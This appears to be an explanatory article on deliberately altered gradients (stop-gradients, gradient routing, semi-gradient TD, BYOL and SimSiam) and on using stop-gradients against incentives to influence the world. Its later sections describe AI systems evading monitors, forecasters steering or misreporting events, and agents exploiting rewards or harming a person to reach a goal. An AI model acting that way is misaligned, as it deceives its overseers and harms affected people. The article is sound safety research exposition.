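# Deliberately altered gradients as a tool for shaping what neural networks learn

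## How a gradient trains a network and how it can be altered

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training starts from more or less arbitrary weights and changes them little by little until the outputs suit the task. Training usually computes these changes from the gradient of a loss. The loss is a single number that measures how bad the outputs are, and the gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. Some training methods deliberately alter the gradient by blocking, replacing or discarding part of it, or by letting certain examples change only certain weights. Researchers have used altered gradients to stabilize training, to train through steps that have no useful derivative and, more recently, to control where in a network a capability ends up so that they can delete it.

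### The backward pass

Gradient descent moves each weight a small distance against its own entry in the gradient:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent.

A network is a chain of simple operations, and the chain rule of calculus gives the derivative of the whole chain as the product of the derivatives of its operations. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, might compute h = a·x and then y = b·h, with a loss of half the squared difference between y and the right answer. If x = 2, a = 3, b = 0.5 and the right answer is 1, the forward pass gives h = 6, y = 3 and a loss of 2.

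The backward pass starts from the loss, which rises with y at a rate of 3 − 1 = 2. Since y changes with b at a rate of h = 6, the derivative for b is 2 × 6 = 12. Since y changes with h at a rate of b = 0.5, the derivative for h is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and since h changes with a at a rate of x = 2, the derivative for a is 1 × 2 = 2. One step with η = 0.01 moves a to 2.98 and b to 0.38, and the loss drops from 2 to about 0.80. This procedure, which Rumelhart and colleagues described in 1986, is called backpropagation, and it computes the derivatives for all the weights in one backward pass, however many there are.

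Where a value feeds several later operations, the contributions add up. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, write the sweep in a form that leaves room for interference. Let D(v) be the derivative that the backward pass assigns to a value v, with D(L) = 1. Then

D(v) = Σᵤ α(v→u) · D(u) · ∂u/∂v

where the sum runs over every operation u that v feeds. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary backpropagation. Any other choice gives an altered gradient, and the forward pass stays exactly as it was.

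### Four alterations

Blocking a path means setting one of those α to zero. The tool for it is the stop-gradient operation:

sg(x) = x in the forward pass, d sg(x)/dx = 0 in the backward pass

JAX, a Python library that differentiates programs, computes the derivative of x² at x = 3 as 6, or as 0 if x is wrapped in a stop-gradient. In the two-weight network, a stop-gradient on h leaves the output at 3 and the derivative for b at 12, but the derivative for a becomes 0 because a affects the loss only through h. If a weight affects the loss through several routes and only some are blocked, its derivative is the sum of the contributions from the others, which can have the opposite sign from the full derivative.

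Substituting a derivative helps where the true one is useless. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so nothing upstream of a rounding step can learn. A straight-through estimator keeps the rounding and replaces its slope:

y = round(x) in the forward pass, dy/dx := 1 in the backward pass

In an example from JAX's programming guide *Higher-order derivatives*, altering the gradient of a rounding function changes its derivative at 3.2 from 0 to 1, while the output stays 3.0.

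Discarding components acts on the finished gradient g:

g′ = P g

where P deletes chosen entries of g, or projects out chosen directions. This alteration is comparatively safe. The product of g with P g equals the squared length of P g, which is never negative, so a small enough plain gradient step cannot raise the loss on the batch that produced it.

Masking by data lets the treatment differ from example to example:

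g′ = Σᵢ mᵢ ⊙ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient from example i, mᵢ is a list of zeros and ones with one entry per parameter, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Masking gradients in this way is called gradient routing. The version in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) computes all gradients normally and then zeroes the ones for parameters that the example must not change. Gradient routing lacks the safety property of a fixed projection, because a weight updated by only some of the examples can move in a way that hurts the other examples more than it helps those.

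The phrase "gradient masking" has a second meaning, unrelated to the masks that route training updates. In research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them, it describes a classifier whose gradients with respect to the input image are uninformative. Tests that rely on those gradients then find few errors, so the classifier looks robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on this effect. Under the conditions set by their own designers, six of the seven failed completely and one failed partially. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of the literature, still lists masked gradients as a recurring reason that robustness evaluations are invalid.

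### Changing the update versus changing the goal

More familiar ways to steer training include adding a penalty to the loss, changing the reward in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), and removing examples from the data. A penalty changes which outputs count as good, and its gradient reaches every weight that affects them. Data filtering removes an example from both the forward and backward passes. Altering the gradient keeps the example and its score the same and changes only how the weights are updated.

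This matters most when the score comes from an imperfect judge. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a monitor to flag unwanted behaviour during reinforcement learning. If a flag lowered the reward, unwanted behaviour that escaped the monitor would get a higher reward than behaviour it caught, so training would favour evasion. In the paper's main method, a flag only determines which parameters the example updates, so evasion brings no extra reward.

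Some published methods change the forward pass as well as the gradient. Shilov and colleagues switch off some parameters in the forward pass on part of the data, and Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, switch whole modules on and off depending on the batch. When such a method works, the masked gradient may be only part of the reason.

### A zero gradient does not freeze a weight

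Few large networks train by plain gradient descent. An optimizer turns the gradient into the actual step, and it usually has a memory. With momentum, the step follows a running sum of past gradients. The version in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) is

vₜ = 0.9 vₜ₋₁ + gₜ, θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η vₜ

If the gradient drops to zero while the running sum is v, the weights keep moving. The next steps are proportional to 0.9v, 0.81v and so on, which add up to 9v. *ANCORA* (2026), which trains language models on problems with checkable answers, uses about ten steps of this drift as a rule of thumb for AdamW, the most common optimizer for language models.

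AdamW also moves the weights by shrinking each one by a small fraction at every step, whatever the gradient is. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) splits an AdamW step exactly into three terms: the movement already stored in the optimizer's memory, the extra movement due to the new gradient, and the weight decay, −ηλθ, where λ sets the strength of the shrinkage. Masking the gradient directly changes only the second term.

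Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, added 32,000 Indian-language tokens to the vocabulary of an existing model. They meant to train only the rows of numbers for the new tokens, so they zeroed the gradients of the old rows, but weight decay still shifted the old rows by about 4% over 8,000 iterations. Accuracy on HellaSwag, an English test of commonsense sentence completion, was 71.5% just after the new rows were added and fell to 34.0%. The team fixed the shift by saving the old rows before each optimizer step and restoring them afterwards. The shift was probably not the whole problem, though. In a later run on Indian-language text alone, accuracy recovered only to 50.0%, because the new rows also compete with the old ones for probability at the output. It returned to the original 79.0% only when the team mixed in some English.

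In the widely used PyTorch library, an optimizer still takes a step for a parameter whose gradient is 0 but skips one whose gradient is missing, according to the reference page *torch.optim.Optimizer.zero_grad*. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* points out that masking may also change the unmasked directions, because the optimizer transforms the gradient after it is masked. AdamW divides each weight's step by a running estimate of its gradient's size, so scaling up all of a module's gradients would not strengthen the update. Ward and colleagues therefore estimate that size from the unmasked gradient, and Roland and colleagues give each group of parameters its own AdamW optimizer.

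### A one-weight example

Blocking a path can reverse the direction of learning, and a single weight is enough to show it. Let the loss be

L(w) = ½ (w − (2w − 1))²

The weight w can be treated as a prediction whose target is 2w − 1. The prediction minus the target is 1 − w, so the loss is zero only at w = 1. The prediction rises with w at rate 1 and the target at rate 2, so the difference changes at rate 1 − 2 = −1. The true gradient is therefore (1 − w) × (−1) = w − 1. Each descent step multiplies the distance from w = 1 by 1 − η, and the weight converges.

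Now put a stop-gradient on the target. The loss has the same value as before, but the backward pass treats 2w − 1 as a constant. The rate becomes 1 instead of −1, and the altered gradient is 1 − w. The update is

w ← w − η (1 − w) = w + η (w − 1)

which multiplies the distance from w = 1 by 1 + η. Start at w = 2 with η = 0.1. After ten steps the true gradient has brought the weight to about 1.35, and the altered one has carried it to about 3.59. The point w = 1 still solves the problem, and a weight placed exactly there stays put, but from anywhere else the altered update leads away from it.

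Each altered step would bring the weight closer to the target if the target were fixed, but the target moves with the weight. At w = 2 the target is 3, so the weight moves up towards 3. At w = 2.1 the target is 3.2, so the gap has grown from 1 to 1.1.

### Temporal-difference learning

The one-weight example is a small case of temporal-difference learning, a basic reinforcement learning method that routinely uses partial gradients. The method estimates the value of a state, meaning the total reward an agent can expect from there on. After the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the method adjusts the estimate V(s) towards r + γV(s′), where the discount γ makes later rewards count for less. It does not differentiate through V(s′), although the same weights produce both estimates. In the one-weight example, the two states have estimated values w and 2w, the reward is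 −1 and there is no discount.

JAX's guide gives an example with three weights and one transition. The temporal-difference update is (1.2, 2.4, −1.2). Differentiating through the target as well changes the update to (−1.2, 1.2, −1.2), which moves the first weight in the opposite direction.

An unbiased estimate of the full gradient needs two independent samples of what follows the same state, and an agent moving through the world normally gets only one. Dropping the term avoids this problem and keeps the algorithm simple, as *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) notes. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls methods that drop the term "semi-gradient" and judges that they converge less robustly than true gradient methods but generally perform well in applications.

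Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, proved that the method can converge for very wide two-layer networks trained with added noise and a penalty on large weights. If the noise and the penalty together have a stronger effect than the moving target, the network converges exponentially fast to a unique solution. That solution differs somewhat from the true values, and they bound the error. Similarly, in the one-weight example, adding a penalty of w² to the loss changes the altered gradient to 1 + w, so the weight converges, but to −1 instead of 1.

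### Does an altered update descend any loss?

An altered update does not follow the gradient of the loss that the program computes. It might still follow the gradient of some other loss, in which case the usual theory of descent would apply to that one. There is a test. Write the update direction as a vector F(θ) with an entry for each weight, and collect the derivatives of every entry with respect to every weight in a matrix, the Jacobian. If F is the gradient of a smooth loss, this matrix must be symmetric:

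∂Fᵢ/∂θⱼ = ∂Fⱼ/∂θᵢ

Both sides are then the same second derivative of the loss, because the order of differentiation makes no difference. If the matrix is asymmetric at even one point, no suitable loss exists. If F is smooth and the matrix is symmetric for all values of the weights, a suitable loss exists.

Putting a stop-gradient on b in the loss ½(a − b)² changes the gradient to (a − b, 0). The first entry changes with b at rate −1, but the second changes with a at rate 0, so the altered gradient fails the symmetry test and no loss has it as its gradient. Training still works, because b stays fixed and a moves to meet it. The divergent one-weight example passes the test, since a matrix with one entry is always symmetric. Its altered gradient, 1 − w, is the gradient of −½(w − 1)², the negative of the original loss. The test result therefore does not determine whether training will diverge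 or whether the weights will move towards anything the designer wanted.

The update in temporal-difference learning is generally not a gradient. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (2020) describes an exception for value estimates that are linear in the weights: the average update is an exact gradient when the process is reversible, meaning that it passes between any two states equally often in both directions. Nota and Thomas (2019) note in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that, with linear estimates and data from the policy being evaluated, the method converges under standard assumptions even when its update is not a gradient. Nonlinear estimates, including those from neural networks, have no such general guarantee.

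Nota and Thomas applied the test to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of an agent's actions directly. The theorem behind these methods multiplies the contribution of step t by γᵗ, but many implementations leave that factor out. In a two-weight example, they showed that without it the two cross-derivatives differ by (1 − γ)σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), where σ′ is the slope of an S-shaped curve and always positive. The common update in that example is therefore not the gradient of any function when γ is below 1. It is still a gradient in some other tasks, such as those where every episode lasts one step and the missing factor makes no difference. They also built a one-weight task in which the common update, even when computed exactly, drives the agent towards a total reward of −99, the worst available, although the opposite policy would earn 99.

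*Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Ponce, Terver and colleagues, 2025) applies the same symmetry condition to networks that learn from unlabelled images and video by predicting one view of the data from another. It proves that the stop-gradient procedure commonly used to train these networks does not, in general, descend any smooth function. Descending the original loss is no better here, because that loss is lowest when the network gives the same output for every input.

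## Stopping the gradient to prevent collapse in self-supervised learning

Self-supervised learning trains a network on unlabelled data by using one version of an example to predict another. For photographs, a common method is to make two altered copies of each image, called views, by randomly cropping it, flipping it and changing its colours. A network called an encoder turns each view into a list of numbers called a representation, and the loss is low when the two representations match. The views differ in crop and colour but usually show the same subject, so a good way to make their representations match is to represent the subject.

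A network can minimize the loss without learning anything useful by mapping every image to the same vector. Researchers call this representation collapse. Contrastive methods prevent it by also pushing the representations of different images apart, but they need many images to compare. SimCLR, a leading contrastive method, used batches of 4,096 images. Two methods introduced in 2020 do without these comparisons and rely on altered gradients instead.

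### BYOL and SimSiam

Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, began with a surprising observation. They trained one network to predict the outputs of another whose weights were random and never changed. They then froze each network and trained a simple linear classifier on its representations, a standard test called linear evaluation. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the random network scored 1.4% and the network that had learned to predict it scored 18.8%. If predicting a poor target produces a better representation, the better representation can serve as the next target. Their method, BYOL, does this continuously:

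1. An online network passes the first view through an encoder, a small projector and a small predictor.
2. A target network, which has its own encoder and projector but no predictor, processes the second view.
3. The loss is the squared distance between the two outputs, after scaling both to length 1. The views then swap roles, and the two losses are added.
4. The gradient updates only the online weights θ, because a stop-gradient blocks the path through the target.
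5. The target weights ξ drift towards the online ones: ξ ← τξ + (1 − τ)θ, with τ rising from 0.996 to 1 during training.

BYOL reached 74.3% on ImageNet. Networks of the same design trained with labels reached between 76.5% and 78.9%, depending on the training recipe.

A few months later Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, removed the separate target weights. In their method, SimSiam, one encoder produces outputs z₁ and z₂ for the two views, and a predictor h turns them into p₁ = h(z₁) and p₂ = h(z₂). The loss is

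L = ½ D(p₁, sg(z₂)) + ½ D(p₂, sg(z₁))

where sg is the stop-gradient and D is the negative cosine similarity, which equals −1 when two vectors point the same way. Each view serves once as the prediction and once as the fixed target.

After 100 passes through ImageNet, SimSiam scored 67.7%. Without the stop-gradient, and with everything else unchanged, it scored 0.1%, the same as guessing. The loss in that run quickly reached −1, its best possible value, and the encoder gave the same output for every image.

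The slowly moving target was helpful but not essential. In a shorter training run, BYOL fell from 72.5% to 0.3% when Grill and colleagues replaced the moving target with the online network's own output, with the gradient stopped. Raising the predictor's learning rate brought it back to 66.5%. The predictor matters more. Without it, BYOL scored 0.2% and SimSiam 0.1%, although both still blocked the gradient through the target.

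### Why the stop-gradient needs a predictor

Suppose an encoder multiplies its input by a single weight w, and an image has two views, the numbers 1 and 2. The encoder outputs w and 2w. The loss is half the squared difference between these outputs, ½w², and its gradient is w. Gradient descent therefore shrinks w toward zero, and the encoder collapses to outputting zero for both views.

If we now block the gradient through the target, the gradient is (2w − w) × 2 = 2w when view 2 is the input and view 1 is the target. With the roles swapped, it is (w − 2w) × 1 = −w. The average is w/2, so the weight still shrinks to zero, but at half the speed. Chen and He point out that the same is true of SimSiam without its predictor, where the stop-gradient exactly halves the gradient of the symmetric loss and so changes only the step size.

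Next add a predictor with one weight p, so that the prediction is p·w·x for an input view x. Averaged over the two orders, the altered gradients are

for w: p·w·(2.5p − 2)  for p: w²·(2.5p − 2)

Both gradients are zero at p = 0.8, whatever w is. At that point the predictor makes its best guess about the other view, and the remaining error is the part it cannot predict. The full gradient for w at p = 0.8 is 0.9w, and all of it comes through the target, because the only way left to reduce the error is to shrink the target. The stop-gradient blocks the gradient through the target, so w can stay at its current value.

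Whether it ends up at a useful value depends on the start. With very small steps, w² − p² stays constant throughout training with the stop-gradient and the predictor, which determines the outcome:

| Training | Starting w and p | Starting loss | Final w | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient, with predictor | 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop-gradient, no predictor | 1 (p fixed at 1) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
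| Stop-gradient and predictor | 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Stop-gradient and predictor | 1 and 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.63 |
| Stop-gradient and predictor | 0.5 and 1 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

In the fourth row, the loss rises during training. In the last row, the encoder collapses even with both safeguards, because w reaches zero before p falls to 0.8.

Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, proved the corresponding results for linear networks of any size. Under their assumptions, removing either the stop-gradient or the predictor makes the encoder's weights shrink to zero. They also found that weight decay gradually equalizes the sizes of the encoder's and predictor's weights. The encoder therefore has to learn what the predictor learns, which matters because users discard the predictor after training.

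The stop-gradient also has to be on the path without the predictor. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) compared SimSiam with a mirrored version whose predictor is on the side where the gradient is blocked. The original reached 66.62% accuracy, while the mirrored version reached 1%, the same as with no predictor.

Chen and He suggested that the predictor stands in for an average over many views of the same image. To test this, they removed the predictor and used a running average of each image's past representations as the target. Accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 0.1% when they removed the predictor without adding the running average. They said this did not explain why training avoids collapse, which remained "an empirical observation".

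### What the theory guarantees

Grill and colleagues conjectured that BYOL does not perform gradient descent on any loss. Ponce and colleagues used the symmetry test to confirm this for BYOL's moving target and to show the same for SimSiam's stop-gradient, assuming a squared distance and smooth networks with a linear last layer. They also proved that, in general, neither procedure minimizes the original loss, and that training, if it converges, generally does not reach a collapsed solution.

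The proof of that last claim only constructs a resting point that has not collapsed, for data arbitrarily close to any given data. It does not show that training reaches such a point from every start, or even that it converges.

Their most detailed results concern linear networks, in which the encoder multiplies its input by a matrix A and the predictor multiplies the result by a matrix B. They assume a squared-distance loss, weight decay of strength λ > 0 and steps so small that training is a continuous flow. If x and y are the two views, the full gradient changes the size of A at the rate

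d/dt ½‖A‖² = −( E‖BAx − Ay‖² + λ‖A‖² )

where E is the average over the data. Neither term in the brackets can be negative, so A always shrinks to zero. Tian and colleagues had needed additional assumptions about the data and the training path to show this.

With a stop-gradient or a moving target, training can have resting points where A keeps all the information in the input, provided the representation has more dimensions than the input. Ponce and colleagues proved that, for all but exceptional data, training that starts close enough to one of these points converges to it. Nothing guarantees that a given dataset has such a point or that training will start near one. In 10,000 simulations with random settings and a single number as input, the stop-gradient led to a useful solution 82.0% of the time and the moving target 92.8% of the time. All other runs collapsed to zero.

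They also trained larger, nonlinear networks on video for 300,000 steps. Neither method minimized the original loss, and the weights never settled. Accuracy at recognizing actions rose under both methods, then fell late in training with the stop-gradient and levelled off with the moving target. The networks had clearly learned something, but the paper says it is "still unclear exactly what they learn".

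### Where the pull towards collapse comes from

Collapse minimises the loss, but training does not necessarily lead to it. In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) studied the cause of collapse using a model without a neural network. Each sample and each class label is a point that can move freely, and training pulls each sample and its label towards each other. If each sample fits exactly one class, every class contracts to its own point and the classes stay apart. Collapse occurs only when there are samples that the model cannot classify consistently, such as mislabelled or ambiguous images.

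The model ties a fraction r of the samples to all the classes at once, and these samples pull the labels together. When everything has come to rest, the position vᵢ of each label satisfies

vᵢ = (1 − r)vᵢ + r v̄

where v̄ is the average of all the labels. For any r above zero, the only solution is vᵢ = v̄ for every class, which is complete collapse. It happens more slowly than the fitting of ordinary samples, roughly by a factor of r, so at r = 0.05 it takes about 20 times as long. This explains why accuracy can climb early in training and deteriorate later.

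A linear projection, which stands in for SimSiam's predictor, does not prevent collapse on its own. With a stop-gradient added, the labels can also settle at different points. If W is the projection matrix, the labels merge along directions where W² has an eigenvalue of 1 and can stay apart where the eigenvalue is 1 − r. Yao and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small network trained on handwritten digits. Without the stop-gradient, accuracy rose and then fell while the training loss kept dropping. With it, accuracy stayed high and the loss levelled off at a higher value. How far apart the labels end up in the model depends partly on where they start, and Yao and colleagues warn that rare collapses can still occur, especially in long runs.

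### Changing the loss instead

A stop-gradient does not change the value of the loss, so it cannot make a collapsed solution score worse. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) makes this argument formally. Its loss trains the encoder to match two views and to predict the representations of hidden patches, with a stop-gradient on the patches' targets. The loss is still zero if the encoder and predictor always output the same constant. Using a moving average of the online network as the target does not guarantee against collapse either, because if the online network converges to a collapsed solution, its moving average does too.

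This is consistent with SimSiam's success, since a minimum can exist without training ever finding it. In the paper's own experiments, for example, a small network trained without a term against collapse scored 38.7% on a ten-class image dataset, well above the 10% expected from guessing. The paper describes this run as collapsed, but by its own measure the representation used 164.5 of a possible 256 dimensions.

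The alternative is to use a loss that penalizes collapse. *Self-Supervised Classification Network* (Amrani, Karlinsky and Bronstein, 2021) trained a network to assign both views of an image to the same class, with a loss that assumes all classes are equally common. The paper proved that putting every image in one class is not optimal under this loss, so the method needed neither a stop-gradient nor a second network. *LeJEPA* (2025) adds a loss term that pushes the representations towards a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction. Training then works without a predictor or a separate target network, although a target network still slightly improves some models.

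When Giakoumoglou and colleagues combined the same term with a contrastive loss, the stop-gradient hardly affected final accuracy, which was 55.0% with it and 55.9% with the full gradient. The full-gradient run nearly collapsed early in training but recovered. A moving target gave 57.5%. These experiments are small, but they suggest that once the loss itself penalizes collapse, altering the gradient mostly affects how smoothly training proceeds.

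An added loss term specifies a property that the solution should have, whereas a stop-gradient only removes one way of lowering the loss, so what the network learns instead depends on the data, the predictor and the starting weights. Theory is beginning to predict parts of the outcome. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) describes two opposing forces acting on each direction of the representation during training. The driving force comes from how the views are made and how well predictions align with targets, while the decay force depends on the predictor's capacity and the data. A direction survives if drive exceeds decay, so counting such directions gives an estimate of how many dimensions the representation will use.

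## Stopping the gradient to remove an incentive to influence the world

In SimSiam, the stop-gradient keeps the encoder from lowering its loss by changing its own target. A similar problem arises outside the network when a prediction affects the event it predicts. A published forecast of a bank run may lead customers to withdraw their money, and a recommendation may change what a user likes. A system trained to predict can then lower its loss either by predicting better or by making the world easier to predict. Similarly, an agent trained on people's approval can raise its reward by changing the people. A stop-gradient can remove the benefit of such influence from the training signal, although the influence itself remains.

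### A forecast that changes its event

Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p for some event, and the publication makes the event happen with probability

q = 0.2 + 0.5p

With squared error, the loss is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. The expected loss is

L = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² measures how wrong the forecast is, and q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event is. Normally a forecaster can reduce only the first term. Here p also affects q, and substituting for q gives L = 0.2 + 0.1p. The full gradient is 0.1 everywhere, so training pushes the forecast down until it reaches 0.

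A stop-gradient on q changes the gradient to 2(p − q), which equals p − 0.4. The forecast now settles at 0.4, which is also the event's actual probability.

| Training | Forecast | True probability | Error term | Uncertainty term | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Stop-gradient on q | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The full gradient gives a lower loss but a worse forecast. It makes the event rarer, which reduces the uncertainty by 0.08, more than the 0.04 it adds in error. Anyone who relied on the forecast would think the event impossible, though it happens one time in five.

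### Fixed points and performative stability

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of this situation. Let D(θ) be the data that the world produces while a model with weights θ is in use. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is scored on its own D(θ). A model with weights θ* is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss when every model is scored on D(θ*). In the forecasting example, 0 is optimal and 0.4 is stable.

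If repeated retraining converges, it converges to a stable model. Starting from a forecast of 0, retraining on the resulting events gives 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.35, approaching 0.4. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough, and if the model's influence on the data is weak enough. Otherwise it may not converge. For example, if a forecast of p made the event happen with probability 1 − p, retraining from 0.2 would alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever, although small stop-gradient steps would still reach 0.5. Hardt (2026) proved in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that if the data contain a nonzero stable signal, suitably regularized retraining converges to the direction of that signal, however large the model's own influence is.

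Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, applied these ideas to an oracle AI, a proposed kind of system that makes forecasts but does not pursue goals in the world. They write f(p) for the probability of an event once the oracle has forecast p, and call a forecast a fixed point if f(p) = p. They assume a strictly proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, honest reporting is the only way to get the best expected score, as long as the report cannot affect the event. Squared error is an example, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. If S is the expected score, the stop-gradient update for a yes-or-no event follows

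dS(p, sg(f(p)))/dp = G″(p) · (f(p) − p)

where G(p) is the expected score of an honest forecast of p. If G″ is positive, the update is zero only at a fixed point, so a forecast strictly between 0 and 1 can come to rest only where it is accurate. Training that starts close enough to a fixed point and takes small steps will converge to it if f has a slope below 1 there.

Ordinary training on observed outcomes gives the stop-gradient update when averaged over those outcomes, even if the code contains no explicit stop-gradient. The program records whether the event happened and treats that outcome as a constant when differentiating the score. A policy-gradient method would instead estimate how the average score changes with the forecast, including through the forecast's effect on the event, and would move towards the performatively optimal forecast.

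Treutlein and Hudson also suggest that an AI trained only on historical data might never learn to steer events, because its predictions can't change the past. This is a hypothesis about how the AI will generalize, and *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) warns that such a model could still start steering once it is deployed somewhere it detects that it has influence. Steering could also arise if the model internally searches for predictions with a high expected score.

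Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, found that a better scoring rule helps only in a limited case. For events with two outcomes, some rules make the error of the best-scoring forecast as small as desired. But under these rules the penalty for the same misreport varies enormously from one probability to another, so a trained model might be accurate near 2/3 and poor near 1/2. No proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are more than two outcomes. In the paper's simulations of 948 random worlds with five outcomes and a standard quadratic score, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of five numbers.

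Combining predictions from many forecasters can reduce the incentive to influence the world, much as a stop-gradient does. Oesterheld and colleagues model a prediction market whose published forecast is a weighted average of the traders' predictions. A trader with a tiny weight can barely change that forecast, so it gains almost nothing from trying to influence the outcome, and its score depends almost entirely on accuracy. If every trader's weight is small, any equilibrium forecast is close to a fixed point, one that remains accurate once published.

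### Accurate forecasts can still do harm

An event may have several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers react to the forecast, and the probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate if published. Stop-gradient training moves p towards f(p), so any starting forecast below 0.6 ends at 0.1 and any above 0.6 ends at 0.9. The expected squared error is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, so the loss is the same whether the bank will probably survive or probably fail.

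Optimizing the full effect would be worse here, because the lowest expected loss, 0.054, comes from forecasting a run with certainty, which causes one with probability 0.946. The stop-gradient removes the pressure towards that forecast, but it does not protect a bank whose forecast starts at 0.7.

Treutlein and Hudson think there is some safety in letting the starting point determine which fixed point the system reaches, since the system is then not selecting one to serve a goal. They also suggest ensuring that only one fixed point exists and that it is safe. But they warn that finding a fixed point could itself have bad consequences, and they consider an oracle safest if it forecasts only things it cannot influence.

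Sometimes no forecast can be accurate. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example based on Covid-19. If the forecast probability of an outbreak is above one half, the authorities act and there is no outbreak. If it is one half or lower, they do nothing and the outbreak comes. Any single probability is therefore wrong. The paper's remedy is to forecast the outcome separately for each response. An outbreak is certain if the authorities do nothing and impossible if they act, and both forecasts are correct whichever response they choose.

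This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response. Even then, *Joint Scoring Rules* points out that a predictor may be able to influence which action people take by misreporting some of its forecasts. The paper proposes zero-sum competition between predictors as the solution.

### Leaving out one path through the world

An agent that acts over many steps affects its reward through many routes, and its designers may object to only some of them. A recommendation service may reasonably win loyal users by serving them well, for instance, but not by reshaping their tastes. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Their method protects a delicate variable Z by changing how training scores an action a:

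ordinary objective: U(a, Z(a))
path-specific objective: U(a, Z(ā))

Here U is the total reward, and Z(ā) is the value Z would have had under a default action ā. The agent gets no credit for changing Z, because the score uses the default value whatever the agent does. It still gets credit for everything else its action causes.

The choice of default affects whether the forecast is accurate. In the forecasting example, suppose q is the protected variable and the default is a forecast of 0. The score then always uses q = 0.2, so a forecast of 0.2 scores best, but publishing it raises the true probability to 0.3. A stop-gradient reaches an accurate forecast because it updates the default to the current forecast at every step.

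Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. It can take a long path for a reward of 1 or a short path for a reward of 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. When the person's position is protected and its default is set to "on the path", the short path scores 0, so the agent takes the long one.

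If the agent takes a random action 10% of the time, it occasionally pushes the person into the river by accident, then takes the short path because the way is clear. The path-specific objective removes the reason to push but doesn't penalize pushing. An agent that is indifferent to a variable may still change it as a side effect. The method is therefore safe only if the variable is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They say stability is hard to prove.

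The method also requires knowing what would have happened under the default. Designers generally cannot learn this from experiments alone when effects unfold over more than one step, so they need a simulator or further assumptions. The simplest approximation is to hold the variable at its current value. Designers can also assume a rule for how it changes naturally, or simulate a default policy they trust.

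*MONA* (2025) limits an agent's incentive to set up later rewards, rather than its incentive to influence a chosen variable. It trains each action on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Rewards that actually arrive later do not train earlier actions, so the early steps of a long plan earn nothing extra if the overseer does not understand the plan. The agent can still exploit flaws in the reward with a single action, which the paper describes as an easier problem to address.

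### An outer loop can bring the incentive back

Developers often train several models and keep the one that performs best. In the forecasting example, a forecaster stuck at 0 has an expected loss of 0.20 after deployment, and an accurate one has 0.24. Choosing by measured loss would favour the inaccurate forecaster, even if every candidate was trained with a stop-gradient.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with two small tests. In both, a learner can improve its future results by changing its environment, but the inner training responds only to the present step. In the prediction test, the learner predicts two random numbers that are zero on average, so the best prediction for both is zero. However, if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other is no longer random at the next step.

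In the reinforcement learning test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. Training ignores future rewards, so the agent should defect. If it often cooperates, it has acquired an incentive to give up current reward for future reward.

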